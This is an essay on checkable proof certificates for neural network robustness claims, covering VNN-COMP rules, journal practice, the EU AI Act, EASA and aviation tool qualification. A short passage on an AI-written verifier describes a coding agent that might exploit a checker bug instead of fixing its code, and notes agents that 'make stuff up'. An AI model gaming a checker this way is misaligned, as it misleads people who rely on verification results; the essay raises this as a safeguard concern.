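Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee, that the right class will usually be among those the system lists. They use examples with known answers to decide how many classes it must list. With 999 such examples and a target of 90%, the developer ranks them from the network's best result to its worst and uses the 900th as the cut-off. Anyone with the data can repeat this calculation. But the 90% is an average over new examples that resemble the old ones, and an attacker can choose examples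 unlike them.

Komendantskaya notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees also lack formal certificates, and that producing them would require theorem provers with good libraries for probability theory. Such a certificate could prove that the statistical reasoning is right, but other evidence would have to show that the samples were fair.

### Language models

The largest language models are out of reach for a different reason, which is their size. Manino and colleagues report that verification is difficult for networks of more than a few million neurons, and these models are far larger. Size alone doesn't always prevent certification, since Murray cites recent work that applies Lipschitz methods to models with a billion parameters. But those methods depend on training that keeps the network's sensitivity low, and ordinary language models aren't trained that way.

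For text, it is also less clear what the claim should be. A small numerical change to a word's internal representation may not correspond to any text. Allowing each of ten words in a prompt to be swapped for any of four synonyms gives a meaningful set, but it contains 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, prompts.

For such models, people can check test records. If a model gives no bad answers to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a set, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the prompts in that set produce bad answers. An attacker who searches for such a prompt may still find one.

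A reader of such a record also needs to know that the answers came from the named model. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for confirming that someone ran a neural network as claimed, even though different machines round differently. It accepts results within set tolerances and traces any dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Some tolerances come from measured errors rather than proofs. A confirmed run is evidence that a test took place, which could be useful where no robustness proof exists, but it does not extend the result to untested prompts.

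### Do certificates give false assurance?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certified guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". Developers who believe their network is certified against attacks may see no need for other defences, although the guarantee covers only one kind of change. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) similarly warns that its own guarantees could create a "false sense of security" in uses such as air traffic control, because a robust network can still be wrong in situations its training did not include.

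The criticism applies to robustness guarantees in general, most of which come without a certificate that others can check. "Certified accuracy" has the same narrow meaning with or without one. Withholding the certificate would therefore not make the claim any less misleading, and readers would also have to trust the verifier.

A certificate can make its assumptions explicit. In VNN-LIB 2.0, for example, an author who wants the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers must declare its inputs and outputs as "real". Roy and colleagues describe this declaration as permission for reasoning that may be unsound for the deployed network. Under version 1.0, verifiers made the same assumption, but the file did not record it.

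This reply works only for people who look at the file. Someone who reads that an independent program has confirmed a network's robustness may well trust the whole system more, even though only the step from verdict to proof has become more reliable. Cullen and colleagues call for research into how such claims affect users' expectations, and without more of that research, nobody knows how often people draw the wrong conclusion. The risk is a good reason to publish the full certified sentence, with its radius and arithmetic, wherever the word "certified" appears.

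Another concern is that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look for counterexamples. This matters most when the network is secret, because anyone who has the network file can run a verifier and get the same information.

The fifth premise therefore holds best when the property comes from an argument about the whole system, as in the car example, and when the developer ships the verified file and controls how it runs. A certificate of local robustness around test pictures is good evidence for comparing networks or verifiers, but much weaker evidence that a deployed system is safe, because the pictures, the radius and often the arithmetic differ from those in deployment.

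## Requirements in competitions and publications

VNN-COMP's organisers run every verifier themselves and decide which verdicts earn points, so they could introduce certificates more easily than anyone else. Journals and conferences have less control over how researchers run verifiers, but they publish the certified accuracies that most readers see.

### A goal without a date

Requiring proofs became part of VNN-COMP's published plans in 2025. Brix and colleagues had ended their 2024 report by suggesting "more rigorous soundness evaluation", without mentioning proofs. A year later, Kaulen and colleagues wrote that "a longer term goal is to require solvers to produce UNSAT proofs", and Ladner and colleagues repeated the sentence in 2026. Neither group specified a proof format, a checker or a year for introducing the requirement.

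The organisers have acted faster on problems that disturbed the results. In a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) described counterexamples that worked on one machine but failed on another, and the 2026 rules already dealt with them. An unnoticed false unsat verdict causes no dispute, so it puts no similar pressure on the organisers to act.

Participants can comment on the rules before they take effect. VNN-COMP (2025) posted draft rules in March of that year and invited suggestions. But VNN-COMP's 2026 call for participation allowed only two months between the final rules, due May 1, and the final versions of the tools, due June 30. Few teams could add certificates to a verifier in that time, so the organisers would have to announce a certificate requirement at least a year ahead.

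The switch to VNN-LIB 2.0, the more precise language for question files, is a useful model. The language's designers released it with parsers for several programming languages. In 2026 every main-track benchmark came in both the old and new versions, and verifiers could fall back on the old one. The organisers aim to use only the new version next year. A certificate format could be phased in the same way, with a free checker instead of parsers.

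### Which verifiers could comply

None of the thirteen teams mentions certificates for unsat verdicts when describing its 2026 entry. NeuralSAT's team does cite *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, its own paper on APTP, the format that records only case splits. Research versions of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN can write APTP files, so both could probably meet a certificate requirement soon, at least for plain ReLU networks. Marabou, which has the most developed proofs, last entered in 2024.

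The other eleven would need different amounts of work. SuperSimple would be among the easiest to adapt because it computes bounds without splitting cases, so its certificate would need only the slopes of the lines it used. It earned credit for 544 unsat verdicts in 2026, which suggests that several hundred of the contest's problems have very short proofs. Agate computes intervals and splits the input range, so its certificate could list the pieces, and a checker could recompute the intervals for each.

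ACT, Bright and Vibecheck compute bounds and split cases, much as α,β-CROWN does. They could record their splits, but they would also have to log the steps of any outside solvers they use. CORA, NNV, n2v, nnenum and PyRAT track geometric shapes that enclose the network's possible values, and a checker would need separate rules for those shapes. SobolBox and the probabilistic modes of NNV and n2v could not comply at all.

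### Four possible rules

The organisers would have to pay for checking and storage. In 2026 the thirteen verifiers earned credit for 13,202 unsat verdicts in the main track, where the time limit averaged 141 seconds per problem. If each check took 141 seconds, checking every verdict would take about 520 machine-hours, as much as running four more verifiers that used their full time on every problem.

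The storage needed depends on what the certificates record. Suppose each proof has 230 cases, the average that *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports for α,β-CROWN. At the record sizes estimated earlier, the files would total about 0.3 gigabytes if they held only splits and 240 gigabytes if they held multipliers. The 230-case average comes from smaller networks than many in the contest, so the true figures could be much higher.

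SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing in 2026. Ladner and colleagues say that renting machines is expensive. The organisers have published their evaluation software so that teams can test verifiers on their own computers. Teams could also check their certificates this way before submitting them, so the organisers would receive fewer faulty files.

A separate certified track would exclude nobody from the existing contest. If α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT entered it and certified all 3,621 of their unsat verdicts, checking would take about 140 machine-hours. The track would expose false verdicts only from verifiers that entered, and it would not change the main ranking. The SAT competition started with optional tracks, but SMT-COMP's proof track never drew more than a few solvers, and SMT-COMP had no such track in 2026. A certified track is therefore a good way to test a format and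 a checker, but it may not persuade many teams to write certificates.

The organisers could instead give extra points for certificates. Suppose an unsat verdict earns 10 points, an accepted certificate earns b more, and certification costs a verifier a fraction f of its unsat verdicts. Certifying then pays if

(1 − f)(10 + b) > 10, that is, if b > 10f/(1 − f).

A verifier that loses a tenth of its verdicts needs a bonus of just over 1 point for each remaining verdict to make up the loss, and one that loses half needs more than 10. Even a small bonus would affect the ranking, because VNN-COMP scores each verifier relative to the best one on a benchmark. If two verifiers prove the same 100 claims and only one certifies them, for a bonus of 2 points each, the other's score drops from 100 to 83. But a false verdict without a certificate would still earn 10 points, so the bonus would not remove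 the reward for guessing.

Requiring certificates only where verifiers disagree would take few resources but add very little, because a working counterexample from one verifier already settles the dispute. In borderline cases both verifiers can be right, because the certificate usually describes the network in exact arithmetic, while the organisers test the counterexample in rounded arithmetic. The greater danger is a false unsat verdict that no other verifier contradicts. The organisers could extend the rule to every unsat verdict that no other verifier reaches. This would cover some of the most doubtful verdicts, but not errors that two verifiers share, such as the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA.

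Checking random samples is more promising, provided that a failed check affects more than one verdict. Suppose a verifier returns 500 unsat verdicts on a benchmark. The organisers pick 50 at random, rerun the verifier on those problems with proof logging on, and find that 45 of the certificates pass. They then give credit for 90% of the 500 verdicts. On average, a verifier gets credit for as many verdicts as it can certify, so a guess gains nothing. Checking a tenth of all verdicts would take about 52 machine-hours. The drawback is that chance would typically move the pass rate in this example by about four percentage points.

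Checking only a random sample of unsat verdicts would save the organisers money, but it wouldn't make the rule easier for teams, since any verdict might be checked. Whether the organisers checked a sample or every scored unsat verdict, eleven of the thirteen verifiers would at first lose all their points for unsat verdicts, though they could still earn points for counterexamples. Those eleven account for 73% of the unsat verdicts credited in 2026.

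| Rule | Who loses points at first | Checking time | False unsat verdicts it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate track | Nobody | 140 hours, if two verifiers enter | Those from verifiers in the track |
| Extra points | Verifiers without certificates, relative to the others | 140 hours, if two verifiers certify | Those submitted with a certificate |
| Only on disagreement | Almost nobody | Very little | Hardly any that counterexamples miss |
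| Random tenth | Eleven of thirteen verifiers | 52 hours | About a tenth directly, but guessing no longer pays |
| Every scored verdict | Eleven of thirteen verifiers | 520 hours | All that the checker can detect |

Requiring a certificate for every verdict is the strongest rule, but applying it to all benchmarks at once would be a mistake. No team could certify its results on the transformer networks, for example, so nobody would earn points for proving anything about them. The organisers could begin with a certified track, then require certificates on benchmarks of plain ReLU networks, and add other benchmarks once the checker supports their layers. If the proofs turned out to be long, the organisers could check only a sample of them.

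The choice of format also affects who wins. ThanhVu Nguyen, who helped develop both NeuralSAT and APTP, also co-wrote the contest's 2026 report. If the organisers adopted APTP as it stands, NeuralSAT would start with an advantage. They could reduce this advantage by letting all teams comment on the format and giving them a year to support it.

### What tool builders gain and lose

Under the present rules, a developer gains no points by spending a month on certificates but may gain a place or two by spending it on speed. In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points and Vibecheck scored 2,279, a difference of only 65.

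alabsystems' *ny*, a newer verifier that did not enter the 2026 contest, shows how this affects design. For fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it can write certificates, in exact fractions, that a separate program can check. Its competition mode switches certificates off "to maximize verify-rate". The developer, Andrew Yates, says the verdicts are no less sound without them. That may well be true, but a user has less evidence for a verdict reached in this mode. A rule that gave credit only for certified verdicts would remove the reason for having two modes.

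The engineering work may be smaller than many developers fear. In a thesis on solvers for optimisation problems, Oertel describes a single checker that works with many types of solver. The solvers can keep their own solving methods and only have to record their steps in the checker's language, which uses inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Neural networks also involve real numbers, so verifiers could not use that checker as it is. But a similar arrangement could work for them, with one shared checker and a small translator for each verifier.

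Graphics processors make logging harder, and ten of the thirteen teams chose a machine with one in 2026. These processors handle many cases at once, and the verifier has to copy the data it logs to ordinary memory and then to disk. A verifier that closes 10,000 cases a second would have to write 800 megabytes a second if it stored 80 kilobytes of multipliers per case, but only 48 megabytes a second if it stored 4.8 kilobytes of slopes. Developers who care about speed would therefore probably prefer a format that stores slopes and leaves more of the work to the checker.

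Outside solvers are another obstacle, since a verifier can log only what the solver reports. NNV would have to deal with several, because it tries Gurobi first and then falls back on two other programs, according to its *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page. Yates allows no third-party solvers in any step that leads to a verdict, so he had to supply his own.

Closed software also strengthens the case for certificates. PyRAT, which came third, is closed source, so most users cannot inspect its code for errors. They could check its certificates without its developers having to publish the program.

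Developers would benefit most from certificates when looking for bugs. If a verifier returns a false unsat verdict, its developer may never find out. A checker would reject the certificate and could point to the case that failed. Some teams already use a weaker test. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and reports an error if a value falls outside its computed range. This detects a wrong range only if a sampled value falls outside it, while a checker examines the reasoning for the whole range.

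A bug caused Agate to produce invalid counterexamples in 2026. Its developer could have found the bug before the deadline by running the network on a few of these counterexamples. Developers have no equally simple test for false unsat verdicts.

New verifiers have the most to gain from certificates. Established teams have years of contest results, but a new verifier has no record, so users have little reason to believe its proof when no other verifier can reproduce it. With certificates, users could trust individual verdicts before the verifier has built a record.

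### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck is an extreme case of a newcomer. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe made it with Claude Code and call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what you want, often without reading the code closely. The program combines most of the field's main techniques, and they do not say how much of the finished code they read.

In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a talk at the University of Tartu, Vojdani (2026) compares the evidence that different techniques give for software correctness. Formal verification yields proofs that a machine can check. AI agents yield counterexamples and explanations, but Vojdani lists their weakness as "makes stuff up". In one example, Vojdani asked an agent to create and validate a program, but one of the program's own demonstrations produced unexpected output.

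If Vibecheck's results came with checkable certificates, the origin of its code would not matter. The SAT competition's main track already gives credit for a checked proof whether a person or an AI system wrote the solver.

Vibecheck had no penalties in 2026, while α,β-CROWN, which people have developed over many years, had one. This record may be better evidence than reading the code, since reviewers often miss bugs. A sceptic could reasonably ask what certificates would add.

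The answer depends on how often a false unsat verdict from Vibecheck could have been caught. Vibecheck earned credit for 1,947 unsat verdicts, and nobody found a counterexample to any of them. But a false unsat verdict can lead to a penalty only if another verifier finds a counterexample that Vibecheck missed. α,β-CROWN earned credit for 1,182 counterexamples and Vibecheck for 1,161, so this kind of miss occurred on at least 21 problems, including six in the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck evidently did not answer unsat on these problems, unless some of the counterexamples were only borderline.

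That is a good sign, but 21 problems are a small test. A verifier that wrongly returned unsat on one in ten problems of this kind would have an 11% chance of avoiding a penalty on all 21. The true number may be higher, since other verifiers could have found further counterexamples. Even so, the clean record is much weaker evidence than 1,947 checked proofs would be.

An AI-written verifier may also share errors with older ones. Vibecheck uses α-CROWN-style slopes, and coding models learn from public code, which includes several verifiers. If a model copied a mistake from one of them, the new verifier and the old one could agree on a false verdict. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat their agreement as fully independent evidence.

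Certificates have their own weakness when an agent writes the code. An agent that works until a checker accepts its output may exploit a bug in the checker instead of fixing the verifier. If the same agent writes both programs, it may also build the same misunderstanding into each. People should therefore read the checker or use one with a machine-checked proof, and the agent should not be able to change it. Reading a checker of several hundred lines is realistic, but few people would read all of a large verifier after every update.

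Yates's verifier already has some of its results checked in this way. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, proofs from a SAT solver confirm all 50 of its unsat verdicts, and a checker in Lean replays those proofs. The proofs concern Boolean formulas, so a reader must also know that each formula matches its network. On another benchmark, a theorem proved in Lean shows that five of nine control systems stay safe forever if the verifier's verdicts about single steps are right.

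### What a published percentage leaves out

A single number in a paper can summarize thousands of verdicts. For example, the 66.04% certified accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network described earlier depends on 6,604 proofs that the reader does not see.

Repeating the experiment would take a long time. The 658 timeouts alone, at 1,000 seconds each, took 183 hours. For all six networks that Ladner and colleagues list, the timeouts took 832 hours. Someone with certificates could skip the timed-out runs, because a timeout leaves nothing to check.

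Researchers could archive certificates for all 6,604 verdicts. The table shows how much space the certificates would take, again assuming 230 cases per proof and the record sizes estimated earlier. Many proofs may be shorter, since some pictures probably need no splits.

| What the researchers publish | Size | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts and a checker | Very small | Run the verifier again, then check its certificates |
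| Case splits | 0.16 GB | Solve an optimisation problem for each case |
| Splits and slopes | 7 GB | Recompute the bounds |
| Splits and multipliers | 120 GB | Multiply and add |

Mathematicians have already published archives of this kind. *An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* (2026) concerns the smallest convex shape that can cover every flat figure of diameter 1. Its proof that the area must be at least 0.834 relies on 6,747,165 certificate records. The compressed records take up 788 megabytes, about 117 bytes each. A separate program, published with the records, checks them with safe rounding. It cannot create or repair certificates, so it is much simpler than the software that produced them.

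Scripts for regenerating the certificates take up the least space, but readers would need the right graphics card, solver licences and old versions of software libraries, which may be hard to find after a few years. In one respect, regenerating certificates is easier than reproducing most experiments, because any valid proof of the claim is enough, even if it differs from the original or comes from another verifier.

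A journal could also ask for certificates for a random sample of the pictures. The researchers would first publish the network and the list of 6,604 pictures on which they claim it is robust, and they could not change either afterwards. The reviewers would then choose 300 of those pictures, and the researchers would supply the certificates. The researchers could create the certificates after seeing the choice, because a sound checker accepts no certificate for a false claim.

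If all 300 certificates passed, readers could be about 95% confident that at least 99% of the 6,604 claims were true, so certified accuracy would be at least 65.4%. A perfect result is unlikely because checkers also run out of time on correct proofs. If 285 passed, readers could be equally confident that at least 92% of the claims were true and that certified accuracy was about 61% or more. The researchers could then report a certified accuracy of 66.04% based on the verifier and at least about 61% based on the sample.

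Some readers will want to check only a small part of a long proof. *A Finite Certificate for the Positive $n=9$ Vasc Inequality* (2026), which proves an inequality in nine variables, comes with a checker that takes an estimated 24 to 35 hours to run in full. Reviewers can also run two short tests that cover only a small part of the certificate. The paper warns that comparing the files' fingerprints confirms only that the files match the archived ones, not that the mathematics is correct. Fixed tests are also weaker than a random sample, because the writers know in advance which parts the reviewers will check.

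### What reviewers check now

Many computer science conferences offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers try to run the software behind a paper, but it is often optional. In the short papers describing their verifiers, VNN-COMP asks teams to give the address of their project. Publishing a permanent archive of the verifier is likewise "optional, but recommended".

Such a review can catch missing files and misreported numbers but not a bug in the verifier, because rerunning the same program usually produces the same wrong verdicts. The faulty Lipschitz program described earlier would have reported the same false percentage every time a volunteer ran it. Volunteers could expose such an error by running a checker instead, often in less computing time.

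A few researchers already go further, though no rule requires it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied networks such as Mamba, which read a text piece by piece and update a fixed-size memory. They wanted certificates that hold for any length of text before a document, so a checker cannot go through every length.

A small example shows how one certificate can cover them all. Suppose a memory value starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by a number between 0.4 and 0.6 and adds a number between 0.9 and 1.1. If the value lies between 0 and 2.75, the next value is at least 0.9 and at most

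0.6 × 2.75 + 1.1 = 2.75.

The value therefore never leaves this range, however many steps follow. A checker only has to confirm the starting value and one step, as with witness circuits in hardware model checking. Xie and Alanwar use a more elaborate version of this idea for networks with several layers. They compute a range for each class's score and certify an answer if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

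They first computed these ranges in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and later rechecked 208,020 archived certificates with safe rounding. No result changed, which is good evidence that rounding had not produced false certificates, although they list some certificates that the recheck did not cover.

Anyone who relies on the second check must still trust the checking program, which has no machine-checked proof of correctness. They must also trust that the computer rounds basic operations as the floating-point standard requires, and that functions such as the exponential are off by at most two units in the last place (an error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for results just above 1). Xie and Alanwar support this last assumption with measurements, not a proof. They also state that their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.

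Their example suggests that a journal could reasonably require any paper reporting a certified accuracy to name the verifier, its version and the arithmetic it used, publish the list of inputs counted as robust, and state whether anyone has checked the proofs. This requires no new technology. For plain ReLU networks small enough for current checkers, the journal could also ask for certificates for a random sample. For larger networks and other kinds of layer, it could accept a verifier's verdicts if the paper says clearly that nobody has checked them independently.

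## What regulators could require

Regulators can keep a product off the market, so they could require certificates even from companies that never enter VNN-COMP or publish a paper. European law and guidance already call for robust AI systems, and aviation guidance allows formal proofs. None of the provisions described here requires a proof that a second program can check.

### The AI Act and its standards

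The EU AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no radius, pass rate or method of proof. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy, but not its robustness, in the instructions for use.

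Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Providers will probably rely on tests to show robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, includes reports of robustness tests among the evidence a provider should have.

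The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under certain EU safety laws.

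Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a system that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The committee CEN/CLC/JTC 21 is responsible for drafting the AI standards and could add a certificate rule to one of them without any change to the Act.

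The same committee helped to prepare ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods. This voluntary international standard was still current in August 2026. It uses "stability" to mean the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. Anyone who sets a stability criterion must define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. Two networks can be compared on such a criterion only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and proves the same objective for both.

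The criterion must also hold across a whole domain, not just for a set of examples. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test pictures seems to fall short of this, because it covers only inputs close to those pictures. The standard is less strict about evidence. According to its introduction, a formal method yields "either a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result". But the clause on stability does not require anyone to keep the proof or check it with a second program, so a bare unsat verdict could satisfy it.

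### What EASA wants from applicants

Aircraft follow a separate route. The AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing matching rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. A September conference paper by EASA (2026) lists only the first proposal among the agency's recent work.

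EASA's more detailed guidance is in a concept paper. Issue 02 dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) took comments on a draft of Issue 03 until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present.

In Issue 02, EASA separates two properties that verification researchers often call by the same name. "Stability" concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, while "robustness" concerns adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. Robustness claims like those VNN-COMP tests therefore bear mainly on stability. Applicants should verify stability in all conditions where the system is meant to operate, including edge cases. EASA expects test cases for robustness in adverse conditions.

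Applicants should then confirm that their verification results are correct and that the stability work covers the whole operating domain. The objectives do not call for certificates, but a certificate would suit this step well. EASA also wants applicants to control versions and archive their records, and certificates could go into the same archive as the network.

EASA and the aerospace company Collins tried out formal methods in their ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing for maintenance staff on the ground. In their April 2023 report, they found that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. They recommended no particular tool. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins, says the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated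 means of compliance", which is a method EASA expects to accept for meeting an objective. Another EASA research project, which had started in May 2022, used these results, and one of its three use cases was drone collision avoidance.

### How aviation decides whether to trust a tool

Airborne software has to meet the DO-178C standard, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools companies use to build and check that software. If an error in a tool could introduce a fault or hide one, the company may have to show that the tool is reliable, a process called qualification. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, explains that a company must qualify any tool that replaces or automates part of the certification work "without its output being verified".

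How much evidence the company needs depends on what the tool does and how dangerous a software failure would be. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the strictest and TQL 5 the lightest:

| Software level | Output goes into the aircraft | Tool checks software, and the result justifies skipping other work | Tool only automates a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (failure is catastrophic) | TQL 1 | TQL 4 | TQL 5 |
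| B (hazardous) | TQL 2 | TQL 4 | TQL 5 |
| C (major) | TQL 3 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |
| D (minor) | TQL 4 | TQL 5 | TQL 5 |

A neural network verifier would normally belong in the last column. If the company used unsat verdicts to justify leaving out other verification work, the verifier would move to the column before. From TQL 4 upwards, a tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. At TQL 5, the company only has to write down what the tool should do and run tests showing that it does.

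DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the method to be sound. Cofer stresses that this requirement applies to the method, not the tool, and that the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers. The Lipschitz program that wrongly certified thousands of digits could have met this requirement, because its theorem was correct. Tests at TQL 5 might also have missed the bug, since it appeared only when a network's weights were very small.

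Cofer's main point is that aviation sets a lower bar for verification tools than researchers imagine. This weakens one common argument for certificates, that a large verifier could never be qualified. At TQL 5, replacing the verifier with a checker would save little paperwork, since the checker would need qualification too. At TQL 4 the saving could be large, because the company would have to document the development of an 800-line checker instead of a 20,000-line verifier. At either level, the stronger reason for a certificate is that it tests the verdict the company relies on, while qualification tests the tool on other examples.

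### Can a checker stand in for the verifier?

DO-330's wording could allow developers to qualify a checker instead of the neural network verifier. If the checker confirms every verdict, the verifier's output no longer goes unverified. EASA's September 2026 paper applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". A neural network verifier is not necessarily an AI-based tool, so the passage supports the argument only by analogy.

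The check's completeness and independence both matter. Marabou's proofs leave out its preprocessing, so a checker that starts from the simplified problem does not fully verify the verdict. A checker is not fully independent if it and the verifier both rely on Gurobi. Running two verifiers and comparing their answers would probably not be enough either. Cofer asks whether either tool in that arrangement would need qualification and answers "Probably".

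Between 2014 and 2016, NASA funded a study of how to qualify formal methods tools, with encouragement from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Companies had rarely qualified such tools before, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the process for Kind 2, a program that proves properties of control software. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), Wagner, Cofer and colleagues also investigated whether a company could qualify a proof checker in place of Kind 2. This is the closest precedent in aviation, but it was a study and did not involve approving a real aircraft system. Tinelli, one of the researchers involved, lists how to reduce the burden of qualifying such tools as his first research question in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*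 (2015).

Kind 2 can also help catch errors in reading the input file. In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli describe two certificates. One proves that the property holds in Kind 2's internal model of the software. For the other, a separate program called JKind translates the same input file, and Kind 2 proves that the two translations behave alike. This does not guarantee that the translation is right, because both programs could make the same mistake, but that is less likely because a different team wrote JKind in a different programming language.

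A neural network checker could use the same approach. Two independently written programs would read the network file, and for a plain ReLU network a third could compare the weights they extract, number by number. That would be easier than proving that two translations of control software behave the same way.

### Railway interlocking

An interlocking stops a signaller from setting points and signals in a way that would let trains collide. Its rules are largely Boolean, such as "this signal may be green only if that section of track is empty", so a SAT solver can prove that no dangerous combination exists.

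Biere lists railway interlocking as an application where certifying the solver's actual runs is mandatory. He says this in one line of a talk and does not name a rule, so the obligation may come from a standard, a customer's contract or the practice of safety assessors. Mebsout and Tinelli offer some support, reporting that Prover Technologies and Systerel, two firms that work on railway signalling, had already used the technique of comparing two independent translations.

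Railways provide some evidence that companies can work with checked proofs in a safety-critical business, but they are a weaker guide to what this would cost for neural networks. This is because interlocking problems are already close to the form that SAT solvers take as input, and SAT solvers have mature proof formats, while a neural network verifier has to deal with real numbers and rounding.

Aviation has a related practice of checking a tool's output. Cofer suggests that a company could check generated code with a program qualified at TQL 5, instead of qualifying the code generator itself at TQL 1. *ASTERIOS Checker* (2020) likewise describes a certification strategy for airborne software that relies on an automated verification tool.

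### A collision-avoidance network seeks approval

Suppose a company wants approval for a drone's collision-avoidance network like those in ACAS Xu. The network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons and receives five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It chooses among five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The safety assessment requires that it never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The company divides these situations into 100 boxes, each with a lower and upper limit for every input, and a verifier returns unsat for every box.

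| What the company files | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| The network file, its fingerprint, and a description of the hardware, software and arithmetic that will run it | Compares the fingerprint with the file installed on the drone |
| The requirement in words and as 100 question files, with a sample input for each | Reads the conditions, checks the units and runs the samples |
| A list of the boxes | Runs a short program to confirm that they leave no gaps |
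| 100 certificates | Runs the checker on all of them |
| The checker and its qualification tests | Repeats the tests and adds certificates that it has damaged on purpose |
| A proved limit on the network's rounding error | Confirms that each claim still holds after allowing for that error |

Gaps between the certified input regions matter because a set of certificates can be incomplete even when each one is valid. If one region ends at a speed of 100 metres per second and the next starts at 101, no certificate covers an aircraft flying at 100.5.

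The authority could check the certificates without rerunning the verifier. If they matched the averages measured for minimised ACAS Xu proofs, the 100 certificates would take up about 26 gigabytes, and Marabou's ordinary checker would take about 14 minutes to check them. If the Imandra checker were again 2,000 times as slow, it would take 19 days on one processor core, or about seven hours on 64 cores. Some boxes would probably be hard to prove, since Marabou settled at most 151 of 180 ACAS Xu queries while logging proofs. The company could divide a difficult box into smaller ones, or report the claim as unproved and test that region heavily.

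EASA's stability objective needs more thought, because no useful network can keep the same answer under noise everywhere. The instruction has to change somewhere between a situation that calls for a turn and one that does not, and at that point the slightest sensor noise can change it. The company could instead prove that noise never turns a strong turn into "clear of conflict". The verifier would do this by examining two copies of the network side by side, with inputs that differ by no more than the sensor error. This doubles the number of neurons to 600 and may make the proof much longer.

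Heavy testing is a serious alternative to certificates for a network this small. A grid with 100 values for each input has ten billion points, which a computer could test in under three hours at a million per second. Certificates add certainty about the inputs between those points, which is valuable mainly when a rare wrong instruction could cause a collision.

Even if the authority accepted every certificate, it would need evidence about the rest of the system. Bak and Tran found collisions by following ACAS Xu's advice over time, so the company would have to simulate or prove what happens over whole encounters. EASA also expects tests of the network on its target hardware and connected to its sensors, and a plan for detecting problems after deployment. The operating domain also needs careful work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026)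 gives a more detailed one for airborne collision avoidance than earlier studies did.

Certificates would play a smaller part for a network that finds runways in camera pictures. The company could certify that adding slight pixel noise to sample pictures does not move the detected runway too far. ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives rotation by up to five degrees as another change that can be described mathematically. Snow, glare and worn paint are much harder to describe mathematically, so most of the evidence would have to come from tests and from safeguards elsewhere in the aircraft. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues work out a broader safety argument of this kind, using an AI system for runway alignment as an example.

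### A mandate or a conditional rule

Requiring certificates for every high-risk AI system is not workable at present. Article 15 applies to systems for recruitment and education as well as to image classifiers, and many of these systems use networks that no checker supports.

Requiring certificates only in aviation could still make aircraft less safe. Suppose a small ReLU network misses two runways in 1,000 and a transformer misses one. If only the small network can be certified, the rule would exclude the more accurate transformer, even though the certificate covers pixel noise and not those missed runways.

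A conditional rule would cover only companies that use a formal robustness proof as evidence. They would have to supply the certificate and a checker that the authority can run. The company with the transformer could still apply with its tests as evidence, and the authority would judge those tests as it does now.

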